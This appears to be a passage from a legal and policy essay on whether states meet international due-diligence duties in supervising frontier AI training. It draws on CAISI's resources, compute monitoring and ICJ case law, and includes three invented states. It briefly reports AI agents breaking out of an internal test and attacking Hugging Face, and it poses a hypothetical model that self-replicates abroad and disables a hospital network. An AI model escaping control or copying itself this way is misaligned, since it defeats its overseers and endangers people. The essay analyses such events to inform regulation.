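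The last three signs take years to become informative because frontier runs are rare. Suppose a regulator receives 15 applications a year and each has a 5 percent chance of a fault serious enough to refuse it. The chance that no application in a given year warrants refusal is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent, so an assessor can infer very little from one year without a refusal. Over five years the chance falls to about 2 percent, and a regulator that had still refused nobody would need to explain why.

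In the early years of a licensing regime, an assessor should look mainly at the regulator's staff, access and inspections. Conditions attached to approvals are also useful evidence. A regulator that has made three companies improve their security before training has shown more vigilance than one that has approved everything as submitted, even if neither has refused an application.

### A review that lapses at its deadline

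In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed the statutory deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Khan (2026) examined the blueprint line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan accepts that the design has a respectable aim, to avoid putting a single government censor between a company and its users. The company would have to disclose CAISI's findings and would remain liable for severe harm. But disclosure does not prevent a release that the evaluator has warned against, and liability cannot undo a catastrophe. Khan concludes that, because of the deadline, the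 scheme "binds least when capacity is thinnest".

Khan would either fund CAISI well enough to meet its deadlines or replace automatic permission with a time-limited extension. An extension seems the better safeguard, since budgets can shrink after a law passes. If officials had 30 days and could take another 30 by giving written reasons, the company would still know its maximum wait. The law would need to specify what happens if officials haven't decided by then.

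An automatic-approval clause is also harder to defend under international law than an ordinary backlog. A government may not foresee a backlog, but a legislature that enacts the clause has decided in advance to let a dangerous activity go ahead unexamined whenever the regulator is too busy to review it in time.

A new regulator can also fail because its tests do not exist yet. Khan points out that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, and that the blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods later with the companies it evaluates. A law could therefore be in force for years before officials had much to enforce. An assessor should ask when the regulator first ran a test of its own, and who wrote it.

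### Staff and money at CAISI

Published figures for CAISI's budget differ. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Sexton and IFP, a Washington think tank, put the operating budget at $15 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, also gives $10 million, about an eighth of what CAISI's British counterpart receives.

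If an expert costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for at most 33 people and leaves nothing for computers or travel. Khan thinks staffing is the main constraint, because testing a model takes far less computing power than training one, and the government has to compete with industry salaries. An assessor should also ask about recusal rules and cooling-off periods for staff who have worked at frontier developers.

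Congress has considered raising CAISI's budget. In June 2026 a House committee voted unanimously for a bill that would authorize $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but then withdrew it. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire.

The center's leadership has been unstable too. A new director lasted days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute is now also acting director. The center also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials. Two former officials told the Associated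 Press that by November the White House had asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

Some critics fear that this arrangement will let politics shape the center's findings, while others expect it to bring more money and influence. Closeness to the head of government does not by itself discredit such a body. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute also advises the prime minister on AI.

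A foreign assessor has more reason to worry about the lack of published test results from CAISI, because other governments can hardly give the United States credit for tests they know nothing about. In June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its results, and in November CAISI was still not publishing them.

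None of this shows that the United States is failing in a duty to license, because CAISI does not license anyone and the National Security Agency runs the classified hacking tests. But CAISI would need many more staff to do the work that the draft SAFE AI Act would give it.

### Finding a run that nobody reported

A regulator that only reads applications will never find a company that does not apply. Large runs are at least hard to hide. On chips that each perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes:

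10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

The company needs about 32,000 chips to finish in 90 days. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 3,200 to finish in the same time, which a company could more easily pass off as ordinary business.

Cloud providers know which customers rent thousands of chips for weeks, and a law could make them report such jobs. The rule would miss developers that own their data centres, and it could miss a customer who splits the work between providers. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP spread over four providers would use about 800 chips at each, if the developer could co-ordinate training between sites. A provider also can't always tell whether its customer is training a model or serving one to users.

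Regulators could also track the hardware. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies worldwide, fewer than for most nuclear goods. He proposes a registry with a unique number for each advanced chip, a record of every transfer, and random audits. The registry would show a regulator where large numbers of chips had accumulated. It would miss smuggled chips and any sold before it began, and it would not show who was using the chips or for what.

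Remote access makes that last gap serious. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports on Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Shipping records would correctly show that such chips were in Singapore, even though the person using them was in another country.

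The US Commerce Department tried to close this gap in November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round chip controls through data centres in third countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires an export licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule restricts who gets the computing power, regardless of how safely they train. Still, it gives data centre operators a reason to find out who their customers really are, which a training regulator would also want to know.

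Belfield describes a way to check what data centres report. An auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared run. Suppose a secret run occupies 5,000 of a site's 100,000 chips and the auditor challenges 100. The chance of reaching at least one chip in the run is:

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994, or more than 99 percent

However, the challenge shows only that the chip is busy, and most other chips in a commercial data centre will be busy too. The auditor has to compare the result with the site's usage reports, and inspectors may have to visit to resolve a mismatch.

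Employees can reveal things that chip records cannot, such as the purpose of a run or a decision to hide it. But in a secret project few people know the whole plan, and those who do may fear for their jobs. Khan adds that legal protection is limited by its definitions, and that a worker who reports a "severe risk" may later have to argue in court about what those words mean. A licensing or notification law would help even if officials rarely inspected anything, because an employee could report that the company had not filed for a run. Failure to file is a clear violation and much easier to prove than a danger.

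All these methods work worst for small runs. Belfield concedes that his scheme would be much less useful if algorithms improved greatly or companies learned to train across many sites. Due diligence requires only a reasonable search, but a government that had never compared its licence applications with its chip and cloud records could not claim to have made one.

### When a breach arises

A state may be careless in enforcing its rules without yet acting unlawfully. The leading case on when a breach occurs is the ICJ's 2007 Bosnian Genocide judgment, which concerned the killing of more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica by Bosnian Serb forces in July 1995. The court held that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide but had done nothing to prevent it, despite its influence over those forces. Gattini (2007), in *Breach of the Obligation to Prevent and Reparation Thereof*, reports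 that the judges voted twelve to three to find Serbia in breach only of its duties to prevent and to punish.

The Court held that Serbia had to act as soon as it knew, or should have known, of a serious risk of genocide, but would have breached its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide took place. The Court relied on Article 14(3) of the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), under which a breach of a duty to prevent an event "occurs when the event occurs".

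If that rule governs the whole prevention duty, a state could leave frontier training unsupervised for years and commit no wrong until a model did serious harm abroad. There are reasons to doubt that the rule is so broad. The Court said that it was not setting out general law for every duty of prevention. Besson (2023), in *Due Diligence in International Law*, treats harm as a condition of breach for some preventive duties but not all. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) gives the example of a treaty promise to enact a uniform law, which a state breaks by not enacting it. A duty to adopt appropriate rules seems similar to that promise.

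In the road case between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice dismissed Nicaragua's claim that Costa Rica had breached its substantive duties, because Nicaragua had not proved significant harm. Judge Joan Donoghue wrote separately that a failure of diligence can make a state responsible even without material damage, but the Court did not adopt her view. Before any harm occurs, a complaint about poor enforcement alone would probably fail, though a complaint that a state had no relevant rules at all would have a better chance.

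Procedural duties avoid the problem, because a state can break one without causing harm, as Costa Rica and Uruguay did. But proving a procedural breach does not prove the rest of a claim. McIntyre (2011), in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, explains that Argentina wanted the Court to treat procedure and substance as indivisible, so that breaking one meant breaking both, but the Court refused.

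| Duty | Likely moment of breach | Must harm have occurred? |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the risk to other countries | When the run starts without an assessment | No |
| Notify other states, where such a duty exists | When the state should have sent the notice | No |
| Adopt appropriate rules | When the state has known of the risk and had time to legislate | Disputed |
| Enforce the rules with vigilance | When harm follows from poor enforcement | Probably |

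If the duty to assess covers AI, the home state of the company in the first section would most clearly be in breach on the day the training run began without an assessment. Another state could complain about the missing rules before then, but it would first have to win the argument about harm.

### Causation

Causation can come up twice, first in deciding whether a state breached its duty and again in deciding what it owes. The Court was strict with Serbia about breach in the Bosnian Genocide case, holding that a state cannot escape responsibility by showing that its best efforts would have failed, because several states acting together might have succeeded where each alone would not.

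The Court was much stricter with Bosnia on compensation. It would order payment only if it could conclude with sufficient certainty that the genocide would not have happened had Serbia done its duty. It could not conclude this, so Bosnia received a declaration of breach but no money for the failure to prevent. Besson finds the Court's reasoning on breach hard to reconcile with its reasoning on compensation, and argues that complicated causes do not justify abandoning compensation.

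Other rulings have required less proof of causation from claimants. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether the measures a state failed to take had a "real prospect" of changing the outcome or reducing the harm. In 2022 the International Court of Justice reversed the burden of proof for Ituri, a Congolese district that Uganda had occupied, and required Uganda to show that its failures had not caused a given injury. A claimant in an AI case could argue for the same treatment, since the home state and its companies hold almost all the records. The analogy is imperfect because an occupying army controls a territory far more completely than a regulator controls a company.

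Several states would often contribute to the harm from a self-replicating model. One might have let a developer guard the weights badly, a second might have sent someone to steal them, and a third might have ignored copies running in its data centres. If the damage needed all three failures, nobody can say how much each one caused. Besson describes two solutions from domestic law. One is to pick a single cause, such as the most recent, and the other is to divide the compensation equally. If the damage were $900 million, the first state would owe nothing under the most-recent-cause rule and $300 million under equal division.

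### Proof, claims and remedies

In the Genocide case, the Court required proof at a high level of certainty because the charge was so serious. A claim about careless AI regulation is less serious and might face a lower standard of proof, but the evidence would be harder to get. Corfu Channel eases this problem a little by allowing an injured state to rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence when another state has exclusive control of the territory. A claimant could use the developer's incident reports, the regulator's budget and the dates of its inspections to show what officials should have known.

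The state that suffered the damage could bring a claim, but before any damage occurs, it is hard to say which state is injured. Under the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, any state may complain if the duty is owed to the international community as a whole. It can ask for the breach to stop and for reparation to the victims, but not for money for itself. In the climate opinion, the Court said that states owe the duty to prevent harm to the climate to the international community as a whole. A similar argument is plausible for AI because a model could spread to any country, but no court has accepted it yet.

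Getting into court would be the bigger obstacle, since neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's jurisdiction in general. Without another basis for jurisdiction, an injured state would have to protest, negotiate or take countermeasures, such as suspending a trade concession until the other state improved its supervision. Countermeasures have to be proportionate. Besson explains that the measures open to the injured state are more limited than if the home state had launched the attack itself, because the home state is responsible for its own negligence and not for the model's attack.

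If a claim succeeded, the most likely remedy would be a declaration of breach, which is all Argentina got. The Court could also order the state to end a continuing breach, but it probably wouldn't require a training licence. In Avena, a 2004 case about Mexicans on death row in the United States, the Court required the United States to review the convictions "by means of its own choosing". If the Court followed that approach, a state with no check on frontier runs would have to introduce one but could decide what kind.

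Only an interim order could affect a training run already under way. The Court can issue one quickly. In 1999, one day after Germany applied, it ordered the United States to try to delay an execution. A state seeking to stop a run would have to show a plausible right and an urgent risk of irreparable harm, which would be difficult without access to the model.

### Three invented states

Three imaginary countries show how these rules might work together. Assume that the prevention duty covers AI and that a court has jurisdiction.

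Avaria requires a licence before any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its regulator has ten staff, and an application succeeds automatically if nobody answers within 30 days. A proper review takes 150 working days of staff time. The ten staff can supply about 2,200 working days a year, enough for 14 reviews, but only about 210 in any 30-day period, enough for one. If three companies apply in the same month, two will probably get licences without a proper review.

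Another state would argue that this is a licence in name only, because Avaria often grants permission automatically when the deadline passes. The government chose the deadline, knows how many people it employs and can count the applications approved unread, so it can't claim to be surprised.

Avaria could reasonably reply that it has a rule, qualified staff and a power to refuse, and that each application contains the company's own risk assessment. International law lets each state decide what that assessment must contain. If Avaria is a poor country, ten experts may be a serious effort, and nothing has gone wrong so far. Avaria would probably win a case brought before any harm occurred, unless it had let runs start with no assessment at all. If a run caused a disaster abroad and nobody had read its application, Avaria would very likely lose, because its own records would prove that it had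 not been vigilant.

Belmark does not require a licence for training runs. Companies must give 90 days' notice of a large run and admit government auditors. Officials may stop a run because of a foreseeable danger, and last year they halted one for 40 days until the developer had fixed the security of its weights.

The case against Belmark depends more on the law than on the facts. A claimant would argue that customary law now requires states to authorize very hazardous activities in advance, and that Belmark does not require such authorization. It could add that when the previous model can already replicate, a training run for its successor should not start merely because officials have run out of time to examine it. This second argument would have some force if any such run had begun unexamined.

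Belmark can answer that the Court has never required a licence and that its system serves the same purpose as one. The halted run is excellent evidence of this, because officials found a weakness in time and acted on it. Belmark is probably not in breach, and it has a better record to show a court than Avaria, which has the stricter statute. That could change if the auditors stopped visiting.

Corland requires a license only to release a model. Its licensing agency is well funded and has refused two applications. A Corland company finishes a new model and lets its engineers use it to write software, which no law forbids. The model copies itself onto servers abroad, and one copy shuts down a hospital network in another country. Several patients die, and the damage comes to $500 million.

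Here the event has happened, so Article 14(3) does not prevent a finding of breach. The injured state would argue that Corland applied its controls at the wrong stage. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and attacked Hugging Face. After that, every government with frontier developers should have known that a model can do damage before release. Corland had the money and experts to supervise internal use but did not try.

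Corland would answer that due diligence does not guarantee success. It would point out that it had a demanding law and enforced it at the stage where most people encounter AI models, that earlier incidents involved other companies and other models, and that the agents at Hugging Face did not copy themselves. This defence is fair if the government was about to extend its law, but much weaker if officials had discussed the gap and left it open. On balance, a court would probably find a breach.

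Compensation is less certain. Suppose experts agree that a hold point before internal use would have had a 60 percent chance of catching the problem. That is plainly a real prospect, so it would meet the European test. But it probably falls short of the certainty that the International Court of Justice required in the Genocide case, so the injured state might receive a declaration but no money. Besson reports that some scholars support matching reparation to a state's share in causing the injury. A court that took this approach could award part of the $500 million, and Corland would still have to put some check on internal use.
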